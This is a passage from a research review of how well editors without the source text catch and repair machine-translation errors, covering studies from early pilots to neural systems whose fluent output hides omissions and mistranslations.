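The editors made 803 requests and accepted a suggestion 85 times, about 11%. In 286 cases the tool found nothing or did not respond, and in the other 432 the editor rejected all its suggestions. Afterwards, two of the 16 editors called it "somewhat useful", six said its suggestions were poor, and eight saw no need for it. In the second forum study, editors had accepted only seven suggestions from 116 requests, and the volunteers in the 2012 pilot had rarely used a similar feature.

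One likely reason is that the paraphrases came from the same collection of translations used to train the system. They could offer another way of wording a phrase, but if the system had mistranslated the French, the paraphrases might well contain the same mistake. With Google, an editor could at least find out what Plumpy'Nut was.

ACCEPT had proposed more direct help with hidden errors in its work plan. The project would show editors how confident the system was in its translations and warn them when their changes might have dropped or added content. The final studies tested neither idea.

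### Why the 45-to-29 result is misleading

Volunteers who could see the source had edited the same cholera and massage texts. Human judges compared 105 randomly chosen pairs of segments, one from each group, with a reference translation. They preferred the version made without the source in 45 cases and the version made with it in 29, and found the other 31 about equal. Taken at face value, this means editors do slightly better when they can't see the source.

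However, the editors with the source corrected translations from the project's original system, while those without it corrected translations from an improved version, which had more training data, better handling of word order and some adaptation to the subject. The judges may have preferred the texts edited without the source simply because the machine translation was better to begin with.

The editors also differed. The researchers paid native or near-native writers of English to edit without the source. Most of the editors with the source were volunteers from the University of Rennes in France, and some were probably writing in their second language. Even without these problems, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 29 would occur by chance about one time in 12.

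Germann and colleagues note that the systems differed, but still conclude that monolingual editing can match bilingual editing when the raw output is good. The comparison does not support this conclusion. It suggests that a better system might make up for the lack of a source text, but testing that would require both groups to edit the output of both systems.

The researchers had also meant to compare the two conditions among the French-speaking volunteers, but could not because everyone they had asked to work without the source switched to working with it. An earlier round of the project had likewise found that people with even some knowledge of the source language strongly preferred to see the original.

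### Translators without the original

Nitzke's experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Twelve professional translators and 12 translation students worked on six short English texts, mostly newspaper articles. Each person translated two texts into German from scratch, edited Google's translations of two more with the source, and edited Google's translations of the last two without it. Nitzke rotated the texts so that each was used equally often for each task.

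Nitzke then counted the errors in each finished text.

| Errors per text | Edited without the source | Edited with the source | Translated from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Content errors | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

Without the source, the translators made or left more than seven times as many content errors as they did with it. The texts were 100 to 148 words long, so editing without the source left roughly one content error for every 45 to 65 words of English. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The judge would also have had to be very lenient or very harsh to produce it, though a second judge would have made the counts more reliable.

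Surface errors were about equal across the three methods, but the editing program had no spelling checker, and people typed almost four times as much when translating from scratch as when editing without the source, so they had more chances to mistype.

Most of the content errors were wrong information, at 1.95 per text. Missing information (0.16) and added information (0.11) were rare. Nitzke did not count the errors in the raw output, so it is not clear how many the translators failed to notice and how many they introduced.

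The worst example comes from an article about China's links with the government of Sudan. In the English, that government includes a minister whom the International Criminal Court has charged with crimes against humanity. One translator's German version reads well, but in it the government has been invited to a ministerial meeting about human rights violations, organised by the court. The error probably began with the word *geladen*, which can mean "charged" for a battery but can also mean "invited". A translator who saw that word alongside a minister and a court could reasonably imagine a meeting.

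Another error should have been easier to spot. A text about hunter-gatherers said that such societies rarely support full-time leaders, bureaucrats or artisans. In the edited German, they rarely have tourist guides, office workers or artisans. The German *Führer* can mean either a leader or a guide, and the translator picked the wrong sense and made it more specific. Since the text had already explained that hunter-gatherers are nomadic, a careful reader might wonder why it mentioned tourist guides at all.

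Other errors did less damage. In an article about murders in a hospital, the English says that the victims could be considered a burden to the staff. The German says that the murderer considered them one, which may well be true but is not in the original article.

### Experience, research and doubt

Translation experience made no difference to the number of errors of either kind. Nitzke measured experience by adding the years each person had spent studying translation to twice the years they had worked as a translator, which gave scores from 2 to 45. The correlation with content errors was practically zero (−0.06). Experience in translating from English into German apparently does not help much when the English source is missing. Most of the participants had never done post-editing before, though, so the experiment does not show whether people would improve at this task with practice.

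The translators also looked up less when they edited without the source, which was also when their texts had the most content errors. They did no internet research in 51% of those sessions, compared with 19% when they translated from scratch. On average they researched 1.4 words or phrases per text without the source, 2.8 when editing with it, and 5.3 when translating.

This fits the idea that they did not notice many of the errors, but it does not prove it. A translator who suspects that a German word is wrong may have no English word to look up. When editing without the source, translators made 2.7 searches for each word or phrase they researched, compared with 1.5 in the other two tasks. The translators who ran the German back through Google Translate did not know that it had produced the German, and using the same system may have made it easier to recover the original word.

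The professionals did sense that something was wrong. On a scale from −2 (highly dissatisfied) to 2 (highly satisfied), they rated their own work at −0.68 without the source and 0.18 with it. The students were less critical, at 0.08 and 0.67. But readers cannot tell from general dissatisfaction which sentences to distrust. Nobody asked the translators to mark doubtful sentences, so the experiment does not show whether they would have flagged the ministerial meeting.

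Nitzke concludes that texts edited without the source are unsuitable for publication but would usually be good enough for gathering information. The second conclusion seems generous, because someone reading about Sudan to find out what its government had done would get a false and rather favourable impression.

### Why the results differ

In all the comparisons that used the same raw output, access to the source made little difference to the quality of the language but usually affected the accuracy of the meaning. The effect on meaning ranged from none in the French half of the pilot to a factor of seven in Nitzke's experiment. Small samples explain some of this variation, but the studies also measured different things. The pilot counted segments whose fidelity score rose, whereas Nitzke counted the errors that remained, which is closer to what a reader needs to know.

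The editors' knowledge of the source language probably matters too, since a source text can help only as far as the editor understands it. Nitzke's translators read English well and did much worse without the source text. Three of the four French editors in the pilot rated their English at 3 out of 5, so seeing the source may have helped them less.

Mitchell found some support for this in a later study, in which 18 people edited German machine translations of Norton posts and could choose whether to see the English. Those who rated their English higher tended to leave fewer errors of meaning (a correlation of −0.56), but Mitchell tested many such correlations, so one this strong could be due to chance.

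Only one of the 18 editors worked without the source, because this editor knew no English. A forum user had written "I need to know asap please!!!", but the machine's German meant "I need both as fast as possible please!!!" The editor improved the position of "please" but kept the mistaken "both". In another post, someone complained that a program called NU should not have been deleting something. The editor corrected the ungrammatical German to a sentence meaning "But NU should not be deleted", which turned the complaint into advice not to delete the program.

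Two others in the same study could read the English but were not native speakers of German. In the low-scoring segments that Mitchell analysed, their work averaged 4.2 out of 5 for adequacy but only 2.4 for fluency, and anyone who reads German could correct that kind of text.

The effect of subject knowledge is harder to assess. The French editors in the pilot rated their knowledge of Norton products higher than the German editors did (an average of 3.75 compared with 3), which may have helped them guess what a post meant. In the later study, people who had read and written more posts on the forum did no better than the rest. But forum activity is a rough measure of expertise, and nearly everyone in that study could see the source, so they had less need to guess. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an expert would do without the source.

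The quality of the raw output must also matter, since better output leaves fewer errors for an editor to miss. German is hard for statistical systems because verbs often have to move to the end of the sentence, and Mitchell and colleagues found that misplaced or missing verbs caused many of the editors' problems. But an overall quality score is a poor guide to how well an editor will do. In the second forum study, the raw French scored 3.09 and the raw English 3.13, yet editors without the source hardly improved the French, while two of the four clearly improved the English. The same score can come from a text full of wrong word endings, which any careful writer could correct, or from one with a few fluent but mistranslated sentences.

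## Which errors can be repaired from the translation alone, 2015

Koponen and Salmi scored the meaning of every sentence before and after editing, so their results can show which errors the editors repaired and which they failed to repair.

The 48 editors were translation students, most of them at the University of Turku. Each student corrected a Finnish translation of one of two English articles, either one from *The Economist* about how people use telecommunications or one from *Time* about a new insect in Britain. Finnish examiners had used both articles to test school-leavers' English, and neither required specialist knowledge. Google's statistical system and a rule-based system from the company Sunda had each translated both articles, and 11 to 13 students worked on each of the four translations.

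The students had to turn the text into fluent Finnish according to their own understanding of it. Instead of editing a sentence, they could mark it "nothing to correct" or "unintelligible".

Only 30 of the 120 sentences in the raw output had the right meaning, and 24 of those contained language errors. The rule-based system produced 21 of the 30.

### Repaired, flagged or passed on

About a dozen students worked on each sentence, producing 1,444 results. They edited the sentence in 1,036 of these. Some of these sentences already had the right meaning, so the 49.8% success rate does not measure how often students repaired errors. Regrouping Koponen and Salmi's counts makes the results clearer, although the totals below do not appear in their paper.

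| Outcome | Raw meaning wrong (1,082) | Raw meaning right (351) |
|---|---|---|
| Right meaning at the end | 303 (28%) | 270 (77%) |
| Marked "unintelligible" | 310 (29%) | 21 (6%) |
| Wrong meaning, not marked | 469 (43%) | 60 (17%) |

(The table omits 11 sentences that students neither edited nor marked.)

When the machine translation had the wrong meaning, the students corrected it a little more than a quarter of the time. They edited 763 of these sentences and corrected 303, so 60% of attempted repairs failed. Meaning was judged strictly, with one wrong detail counting the same as nonsense, but an editor's decision to rewrite a sentence was still poor evidence that they had understood it.

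The "unintelligible" label was much more reliable. In 94% of the cases where students used it, the raw meaning was wrong, but they didn't use it often enough. This may be because the label was for sentences that made no sense, so a student who had worked out a plausible meaning had no reason to choose it, even if unsure of that meaning. Unlike Schwartz's expert, students could not hand in a repair marked as doubtful.

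Editing also made many of the remaining errors harder to see. Koponen and Salmi (2017) recall in *Post-editing quality* that nearly half of the edited sentences still contained language errors. Of these, 210 had the right meaning, so at most about 310 of the 520 sentences with the wrong meaning contained language errors. The other 210 or so must have been correct Finnish with the wrong meaning, compared with only 25 of the 1,036 sentences before editing. Even allowing for those 25, and for sentences whose meaning had been right at first, editing had removed the language errors from well over a hundred sentences without correcting their meaning.

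### Spoiling sentences that were right

The students edited 273 sentences whose raw machine translation had the right meaning, and they spoiled 60 of them (22%). Most of the 273 contained language errors, so the students had good reason to edit them.

Students sometimes lost the meaning of sentences that needed no correction. The six fully correct raw sentences account for 65 results. Students rightly left them alone 32 times, marked them "unintelligible" three times and edited them 30 times, losing the meaning in eight of those edits.

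All these results come from only 30 different raw sentences, so a few awkward ones could have raised the 22%. Editing still helped overall, increasing the share of results with the right meaning from 24% to 40%. But triage doesn't protect against this kind of damage, because editors will probably trust a sentence they have just rewritten to their own satisfaction.

Editors who can see the source also damage correct text. In Koponen and Salmi's 2017 study, five students edited a Finnish translation of instructions from the BBC website with access to the English source. Of the 679 words they edited, 59 ended up wrong, 36 of them because of unnecessary changes. About 13% of the unnecessary changes introduced an error. This is lower than the earlier 22%, but the comparison doesn't show how much seeing the source helps editors avoid damaging correct text. The 2017 figure is per word and includes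 grammar and spelling errors, while the earlier one is per sentence, and an editor has several chances to introduce an error in each sentence.

### Temnikova's ranking of errors

To find out what kinds of error caused the trouble, Koponen and Salmi used a ranking from Temnikova (2010), in *Cognitive Evaluation Approach for a Controlled Language Post-Editing Experiment*. Temnikova had been testing whether emergency instructions in simplified English were easier to translate by machine, and wanted to know how much mental effort the remaining errors would cost an editor. The ranking runs from the easiest type to the hardest:

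1. The right word in the wrong form
2. A synonym in the wrong style
3. A wrong word
4. An extra word
5. A missing word
6. A mistranslated idiom
7. Wrong punctuation
8. Missing punctuation
9. A single word in the wrong place
10. A whole phrase in the wrong place

The ranking comes from research on reading and working memory. An editor needs only to recall a grammar rule to correct a wrong ending, but correcting the order of phrases requires keeping the whole sentence in mind and working out how its parts relate.

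The supporting evidence was thin. Temnikova used two texts of about 140 words each and analysed the errors in their Bulgarian, Russian and Spanish translations. The simplified text had fewer of the errors ranked as hard to correct, and editors finished it about 20% faster on average across seven languages. This fits the ranking but does not test the position of any one error type. The Russian translations had no word-order errors, probably because Russian word order is flexible, and Temnikova concluded that the ranking should vary by language.

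A ranking by effort also assumes that the editor can find the answer by working hard enough. That is reasonable when the editor has the source and can restore a missing word from it. Without the source, the editor may not be able to work out the missing word, however hard they try.

### How well the ranking fits

Koponen and Salmi compared the 31 sentences that at most one student got right with 11 that the machine had mistranslated but that all or all but one of the students corrected.

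| | Easy sentences (11) | Hard sentences (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 13 words | 24 words |
| Average number of errors | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Main types of error | Wrong forms, typing errors, wrong style | Wrong words, missing words |
| Idiom and word-order errors | None | Some |

The two ends of the ranking roughly match Temnikova's. But the easy sentences contain only about 29 errors in total, so their lack of idiom and word-order errors could be partly due to chance. When a sentence has seven or eight errors, it is also hard to tell which one kept the students from correcting it.

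Punctuation errors do not fit Temnikova's ranking, which places them near the hard end. They appeared in both easy and hard sentences, and students generally corrected them when they were the only errors. Many were simple, such as extra quotation marks. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, found much the same when editors could see the source. Wrong punctuation appeared only in the sentences they edited quickly, although missing punctuation was slightly more common in the slow ones.

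Word-form errors are the easiest type in the ranking, but in Finnish they can make a sentence impossible to repair. English shows who did what to whom mainly through word order and prepositions, whereas Finnish does this largely through endings, and a single noun can have about 2,000 forms. A wrong ending may be a minor flaw, or it may remove the only sign of how two words are related.

### Errors that the rest of the sentence can settle

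In the insect article, a spider "turned out to be quite common" in the Canary Islands. The statistical system put the Finnish adjective for "common" in the plural. The noun and verb were singular, so readers could tell from the sentence alone that the adjective was wrong, and 11 of the 12 students corrected it.

A sentence from the telecommunications article had five errors, and all 12 students still got it right. In the original, the director of a food factory near Geneva tried to ban mobile phones from the factory floor, but the workers revolted and he had to give in. The Finnish translation said that he banned the phones from entering, but anyone familiar with workplaces can infer what happened. The rule-based system also left "food-processing" in English. This caused little trouble for Finnish students, who learn English at school, but an editor who knew no English would have had a harder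 time.

The sentence about giving the insect a proper Latin name shows how much the number of errors matters. The rule-based version had three, including "proper noun" for "proper name", and 10 of the 11 students corrected it, probably because they knew that species have Latin names. The statistical version had 11 errors, and only one of 12 students recovered the meaning. Seven of the 11 were words in the wrong form, which Temnikova considers the easiest type to correct. An editor can correct one ending by looking at the others, but this doesn't help when most of them are wrong too.

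Some students were far better at this than others. The best got 26 of 32 sentences right in the statistical translation of the telecommunications article, and the worst got four of 28 right in the statistical translation of the insect article. The statistical system had conveyed the right meaning in at most nine of the best student's 32 sentences, so this student must have repaired about three-quarters or more of the rest. A more skilled or patient editor might therefore have repaired many of the sentences that students got wrong. The 31 hard sentences are a better guide to what editors cannot recover from the translation alone.

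### Errors that take information away

In one of those hard sentences, a researcher had found that people do not make noticeably more or longer calls even when they get unlimited cheap or free ones. The rule-based system left out ten words and translated the finding as "even when people are called, does not increase significantly".

This sentence has two faults. Something is obviously missing before "does not increase", and seven of the 12 students marked the sentence "unintelligible". The other five edited it but failed to correct it. The phrase "people are called" is also wrong, but it is good Finnish and suits an article about telephones, and none of the students changed it. Anyone trying to work out what was missing was therefore relying on a wrong phrase, and would probably wonder what does not increase when people receive calls.

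The insect article mentions "a decade and a half". The rule-based system treated this as the idiom in "that was a party and a half" and produced "quite a decade". Of the 11 students, nine edited the sentence, one marked it "unintelligible" and one saw nothing to correct. Some deleted "quite a", which left "a decade", but nobody guessed that the length of time was wrong.

Unlike bad grammar, these two errors lose information that the text gives only once. The sentence about the spider marks the singular in several places, so when one of them is wrong, an editor can correct it from the others. The sentence about the decade gives the length of time once. With "and a half" gone, an editor has no basis for choosing between ten years and 15. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about words missing from the dictionary. Many of the errors in names and numbers that Koehn's students could not fix were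 of the same kind.

An editor might still work out the correct figure if another paragraph gives the year when the period began, or an entomologist might know it. But either would first have to doubt the translated figure, and "a decade" looks plausible. The odd phrase "quite a decade" at least hinted at an error, and the students who tidied it removed that hint for later readers.

Post-editors who can see the source have little trouble repairing even a badly broken clause. In the 2017 study, the machine translated "unless you ask us not to" as "unless you ask us to be". Four of the five students restored the meaning in correct Finnish, each in a different way. The fifth had the right idea but deleted a grammatically necessary word.

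### When general knowledge misleads

World knowledge helped with the factory and the Latin name, but it can also lead an editor away from the original. In another sentence, a scientist called Barclay doubts that climate change is responsible for Britain's "new inhabitants", meaning the insects. The statistical system left out "new" and put one word in the wrong form, so in the translation climate change was accountable to Britain's inhabitants.

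Half of the 12 students marked the sentence "unintelligible", and only one repaired it. Some left out the inhabitants. Another wrote that Barclay doubted that climate change was responsible for the inhabitants' *concerns*. One reversed the sentence, so that Barclay doubted whether Britain's inhabitants were responsible for climate change. That opinion is often in the news and probably sounds more familiar than the original, but it misrepresents Barclay, a scientist who was talking about insects, as a climate sceptic.

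Knowledge of English could also have helped with one of the hard sentences, but apparently did not. In it, a researcher had based her work partly on "asking people to keep logbooks". The rule-based system parsed "asking" as a noun and "people" as a verb, and produced Finnish for "the asking populates". Someone who knows that "people" can be a verb in English might have traced the mistake to its cause. None of the students recovered the meaning, but the sentence contained ten errors, and a different one may have stopped them.

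### Other evidence on types of error

Koponen's dissertation compares these results with those of Krings, who counted how often translators working without the source corrected each type of error. The translators corrected errors of word order, punctuation and style more than 90% of the time. They corrected only 54% of errors in which a word had changed its part of speech, like "people" in the logbook sentence.

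Krings's result for word order contradicts Temnikova's ranking, in which word order is the hardest type of error. Koponen found it neither especially easy nor especially hard to correct in the Finnish experiment, and suggests this is partly because Finnish word order is fairly free. The difficulty also depends heavily on which words are misplaced. An English reader can easily correct "a car red", but can't tell from "the dog bit the man" that the two nouns have changed places.

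Krings's translators corrected 79% of the errors across all types. This rate is not directly comparable with the much lower Finnish results, because a sentence is right only if the editor deals with every error that affects its meaning. An editor with a 79% chance of correcting each error would fix all three in a three-error sentence only about half the time. According to Krings, the errors that remained also seriously changed the meaning of the sentences. He found that working without the source was slightly faster than with it, but did not consider it a workable method.

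Koponen concludes that editors can correct some language errors without the source, but not other types that affect the meaning more seriously. Mistranslated words, idioms and missing information were the hardest to recover. The type of error is only a rough guide, though, because the same type can be harmless in one sentence but seriously damage the meaning of another. Koponen also warns that students who left punctuation errors in the text may not have noticed them or may not have thought them worth correcting, and the experiment cannot show which.

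More recent work on a different language suggests that readers without the source cannot detect similar types of error. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four professional translators to mark errors in Portuguese translations by Microsoft and DeepL, first without the English and a week later with it. They judged that a reader could detect 325 of the 333 reported errors from the Portuguese alone. Their examples of the exceptions are omissions and wrong but plausible words. One system omitted a sentence telling eBay customers that they need an account to bid in an auction. Another example is a translation that described a "steep" mountain ridge as "incredible".

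The 98% figure offers limited reassurance because it covers only reported errors and relies on Picinini and Castilho's judgment of what a reader could notice. An ordinary reader might notice less. The figure also does not measure whether a reader could repair the errors. Six of the eight undetectable errors were major, compared with 44% of the rest.

The table below collects the evidence on each type of error. It describes tendencies, and most of the evidence comes from English articles translated into Finnish.

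| Type of error | Noticed? | Repaired? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form, relations still clear | Usually | Usually | The other words show which form is needed |
| Wrong word forms, relations unclear | Usually | Rarely | Several meanings fit the same words |
| Punctuation | Not always | Usually, if the editor bothers | It seldom changes the meaning |
| Word order | Usually, if the result is odd | Often, depending on the language | The right words are all there |
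| Wrong part of speech | Usually | About half the time | The structure of the sentence is lost too |
| Wrong word that does not fit | Usually | Sometimes | General or expert knowledge may supply the right one |
| Wrong word that fits | Rarely | Rarely | The editor has no reason to doubt it |
| Mistranslated idiom | Sometimes | Rarely | The original words have disappeared |
| Missing words that leave a gap | Usually | Rarely | The gap does not show what filled it |
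| Missing words that leave no gap | Rarely | Rarely | The sentence looks complete |

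## Neural systems and errors that read well, 2016 to 2021

The Finnish students in Koponen and Salmi's experiment rarely caught a wrong word that fitted its sentence or an omission that left no obvious gap. They were editing rule-based and statistical output, where many other errors were easy to see. In 2016 Google and Systran began to adopt neural systems, which made fewer errors overall, but their errors in meaning were harder to notice. Newer systems have overtaken those that researchers tested between 2016 and 2021, so the results do not show the quality of output an editor would receive in 2026.

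### How the output stays fluent

A statistical system's model of the target language covers only a few words at a time, so a badly chosen chunk often clashes with its neighbours. Koehn and Knowles explain in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that a neural system takes account of everything it has written so far. Those earlier words help it keep the grammar consistent, but it can also rely on them to continue the sentence when the source has little influence.

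Suppose a neural system begins its translation of the syrup leaflet with "Give" instead of "Do not give". Each later word has to fit "Give". After "children who have a", the English alone makes "fever" or "cough" a likely next word. Nothing in the finished sentence shows that "not" is missing.

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, also point out that neural systems lack the explicit mechanism statistical systems have for covering the whole source sentence. A statistical system has to account for every chunk of the source, though it can still lose a word, for example by choosing a translation of a chunk that leaves the word out.

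Later research measured how much the source text and the translation so far each contribute to a neural system's next word. In training, the system usually continues a correct translation, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that training methods that reduce this mismatch increase the influence of the source. This fits the idea that ordinary training makes systems rely too much on their own earlier words.

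In the extreme case, called a hallucination, the output is fluent but unrelated to the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the partial translation. The source words then contributed very little to the rest of the output. Hallucinations that arise on their own may not all have the same cause.

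Koehn and Knowles give a less extreme example, the German *die Polizei ihn einkesselte* ("the police closed in on him"), whose verb had not appeared in the training data. Their statistical system left the verb in German, producing "police einkesselte him", while their neural system wrote "police stabbed him". An editor with no German would see that the first version was unfinished but could miss the error in the second, because it is a plausible English sentence.

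Although the two systems had the same BLEU score on the test set (34.5 out of 100), the neural system left out more of the source text. An automatic comparison with the source suggested that it had dropped 3,769 of 64,379 words (5.9%) and the statistical system 2,274 (3.5%), though some of these words may have needed no English equivalent.

### The same sentences from three kinds of system

*A Fine-grained Error Analysis of NMT, PBMT and RBMT Output* (Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that errors became harder to see. It compares Dutch translations of 665 English sentences from non-fiction, journalism and organisations' external communications. The rule-based translations came from Systran, and the others came from Google, before and after it switched from statistical to neural translation.

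For every omission, an annotator judged whether a reader of the Dutch alone could tell that something was missing.

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without errors | 81 (12%) | 130 (20%) | 217 (33%) |
| Fluency errors | 1,831 | 1,531 | 719 |
| Accuracy errors | 1,309 | 741 | 472 |
| All omissions | 43 | 115 | 62 |
| Hidden omissions | 3 (7%) | 26 (23%) | 43 (69%) |

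The neural system made about half as many omissions as the statistical one, but more of them were hidden. A rise from 26 to 43 hidden omissions would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the increase in number is less certain than the increase in share. The neural omissions were slightly longer, averaging 1.5 words against 1.1, and more often involved content words such as nouns and verbs.

Some hidden omissions mattered more than others. One English sentence was about a medical project "with which we would like to collaborate more effectively". The Dutch translation left out "would like to", so it presented a wish as a fact. In another sentence, the translation of "Grossman told me" left out only "me".

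The 69% figure covers only omissions, the one type of error the annotator checked for visibility, and these made up 13% of the neural system's accuracy errors. Mistranslations were much more common, and some must have been easy to notice. For example, an advertising screen that was to "grace the streets of Glasgow" became one that would graze them. Van Brussel and colleagues counted 44 neural mistranslations unrelated in meaning to the source word, compared with nine from the statistical system. They also found that a badly chosen Dutch word was often the clue to a mistranslation.

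The change affected software as well as people. Tezcan, Hoste and Macken (2019) studied how well a program could estimate the quality of statistical machine translation from the translated text alone. Statistical output often contains faulty grammar and unidiomatic word choices. Such a program cannot detect an omission that leaves no trace in the Dutch translation.

Fluent errors can also get past editors who have the source. Van Brussel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues in which professional translators said neural errors were harder to identify. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) notes that very fluent output can make post-editing more demanding and error-prone. But a bilingual editor who suspects a problem can check the source. According to *Exploring Adequacy Errors in Neural Machine Translation* (Ustaszewski, 2019), this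 is the only way to detect omissions and additions in otherwise flawless neural output.

### Text unlike the training data

Müller and colleagues trained a statistical and a neural system on German-English medical texts, then tested both on other kinds of text, including laws, software documentation, the Koran and film subtitles. On these other texts, the statistical system had an average BLEU score of 11.8 and the neural system 11.7.

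Müller then judged 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had translated them. He rated adequacy against the German and fluency from the English alone. The table shows how many translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent.

| | Medical text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |

By this measure, the neural system was no worse than the human translators on medical text, but about a third of its translations of unfamiliar text were fluent enough to mislead someone. Although only one person judged the translations, a few disputed sentences could not explain the gap between 4% and 35%.

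A careful reader would notice some of these errors. A subtitle meaning "But be subtle about it" became a sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients with kidney problems. Anyone reading the subtitles in order would know something had gone wrong, but the same sentence would be much harder to catch in a medical report.

Koehn and Knowles found errors that were harder to notice. Their neural system trained on translations of the Koran turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls." A statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which was plainly wrong. Statistical errors were not always so obvious, though. The statistical system trained on the Koran produced "And you see."

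### How often fluent output was completely wrong

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, looked for this problem in 36 systems that translated TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language they built three statistical and three neural systems, training one of each kind on general text, one on TED talks, and one on general text followed by adaptation to the talks.

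Their program estimated fluency from how likely the words were to follow one another in English. It estimated adequacy by comparing the translation with a reference, using BLEU and a measure of similarity in word meaning. A translation counted as fluent but inadequate if it passed the fluency test and failed both adequacy tests.

Less than 2% of every system's output fell into this category. The neural systems consistently had higher rates than the statistical ones, even when their BLEU scores were similar. Adapting the neural systems to TED talks reduced the problem.

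One Chinese sentence means that crow parents also teach their children such skills. The general neural system translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". The statistical system trained on the same text produced clumsy English, but its translation still mentioned the parents, the children and the skills.

Martindale and colleagues thought that even 2% was probably too high, because their program often classified awkward sentences as fluent. That is reasonable for translations as far from the source as the one about going to bed. But they had set the adequacy limit using pairs of unrelated sentences, so only translations that matched their references very poorly failed. The syrup leaflet without "not" would share nearly all its words with the reference and pass. The 2% figure therefore estimates how often systems produced something almost unrelated to the source, and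 is little help in estimating how often they made smaller hidden errors.

### What readers missed in online reviews

In *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, Popović (2020) studied errors of every size in Croatian and Serbian translations of 222 English film and product reviews. The translations, which Google, Bing and Amazon produced in January 2020, contained about 1,500 sentences and 19,837 words.

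The annotators were researchers and students in computational linguistics who spoke Croatian or Serbian natively and were fluent in English. They first read each translated review without the English, marking anything they could not understand as a major problem and anything understandable but ungrammatical or clumsy as a minor one. About two weeks later, they compared the same translations with the English and marked adequacy errors, treating a change in meaning as major.

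They found major adequacy errors in 1,963 words, about a tenth of the text.

| How the wrong words had seemed without the English | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully comprehensible | 588 | 30% |
| Comprehensible with minor problems | 490 | 25% |
| Incomprehensible | 885 | 45% |

The first group would have misled a reader completely. An average review of about 90 words contained between two and three such words. Popović calls the second group potentially misleading. These words may be just as dangerous for a monolingual post-editor, because tidying the grammar removes the only sign that the translation is wrong.

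Of the 1,887 words that readers had marked as incomprehensible, 1,002 (53%) had the right meaning or nearly the right one. Often an error elsewhere in the sentence had made them hard to understand. In triage, a bilingual who received the whole sentence might still find the real error, but an editor who tried to repair the sentence alone could easily change the wrong words.

Popović reports that about 70% of omissions were hidden from readers who did not have the English source. The exact figure, 71.5%, is a share of all the places where annotators marked something missing, and in 19.2% of those places nothing was actually missing. Excluding these false alarms, the readers missed about 88% of the real omissions. When they suspected a gap, they were wrong two times in three.

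This is worse than the 69% in the Dutch study, but the tasks differed. Van Brussel's annotator knew that an omission was there and judged whether it could be detected from the Dutch, while Popović's readers had to notice it themselves, as a post-editor would.

### Errors that misled and errors that did not

Ambiguous words were the most common cause of fully misleading errors, accounting for 24% of the words affected. The system chose a real meaning of the word, but not the one the reviewer intended. In a film review, the ghost of a mummy became the ghost of somebody's mother. In another review, "extremely uncomfortable" became "extremely awkward".

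Other common causes were more general mistranslations (6%), word-by-word translation (5%) and badly translated noun phrases (4.4%). English can put nouns side by side, as in "grill cover", but Croatian and Serbian usually need a different construction. Spelling mistakes in the English, verbs that did not agree with their subjects, and untranslated words each caused 3.8%.

These categories would not help an editor decide which sentences to distrust. Ambiguous words also caused 27% of the serious errors that readers found incomprehensible. The better a wrong meaning fitted the sentence, the harder it was to notice. Someone who knew the film might have wondered about the mother's ghost, but would have been less likely to question an awkward product.

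The annotators' knowledge of English may have affected the results. Untranslated English words probably didn't mislead anyone who could read them, and other readers would easily have noticed them. A literal translation may also have seemed clear because the annotators could guess the English behind it. The 30% figure may therefore be slightly too high for readers who know no English. Popović suggested using monolingual annotators in future work.

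Popović's annotators gave more than 70% of words the same label. *A Reproduction Study of an Annotation-based Human Evaluation of MT Outputs* (Popović and Belz, 2021) repeated the Croatian part of a related study by Popović with new evaluators. The rates of major errors correlated with the original ones at above 0.9, though the scores for individual systems were less reproducible for major errors than for minor ones. This suggests that the method can compare systems fairly well, but that the exact percentages depend partly on the evaluators.

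Popović's *On nature and causes of observed MT errors* (2021) extended the analysis to 3,334 segments and ten systems. Omissions caused 2.9% of the errors annotators marked when they could see the English source, but only 1.4% of those they marked without it. The share of marked words with no identifiable cause was also higher without the source, at 38% compared with 28%. As in the earlier study, people who read only the translation missed omissions and marked correct words as errors.

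### Trust after a bad translation

An editor who trusts a system is likely to be less suspicious of its output. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how different errors affect that trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five short passages of machine-translated news, supposedly all from one system. The first three and the last were good translations. For the fourth, one group saw another good translation, one saw a fluent but wrong translation, and one saw a clumsy but more accurate one.

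Participants rated their trust in the system after reading each passage, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. Martindale and Carpuat expected fluent but wrong translations to reduce trust the most, because participants would discover that they had been misled.

Instead, average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered after the next good one. The misleading translation had no significant effect, even though participants had seen the correct version. Their trust in that passage rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.11, which could easily be due to chance.

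The experiment cannot establish that people care more about style than accuracy, though perhaps they do. Each group saw only one bad example, and nobody checked whether participants had understood the human translation or noticed how it differed. Participants also had nothing at stake. Martindale and Carpuat later studied a more consequential use, scanning foreign documents for intelligence analysis, in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (2025). The problem is worse for editors who never see a correct version, because they would have no chance to lower their trust.

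Both this paper and a later one mention a case in which that trust had serious consequences. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The officers had not consulted an Arabic speaker.

### Believable translations

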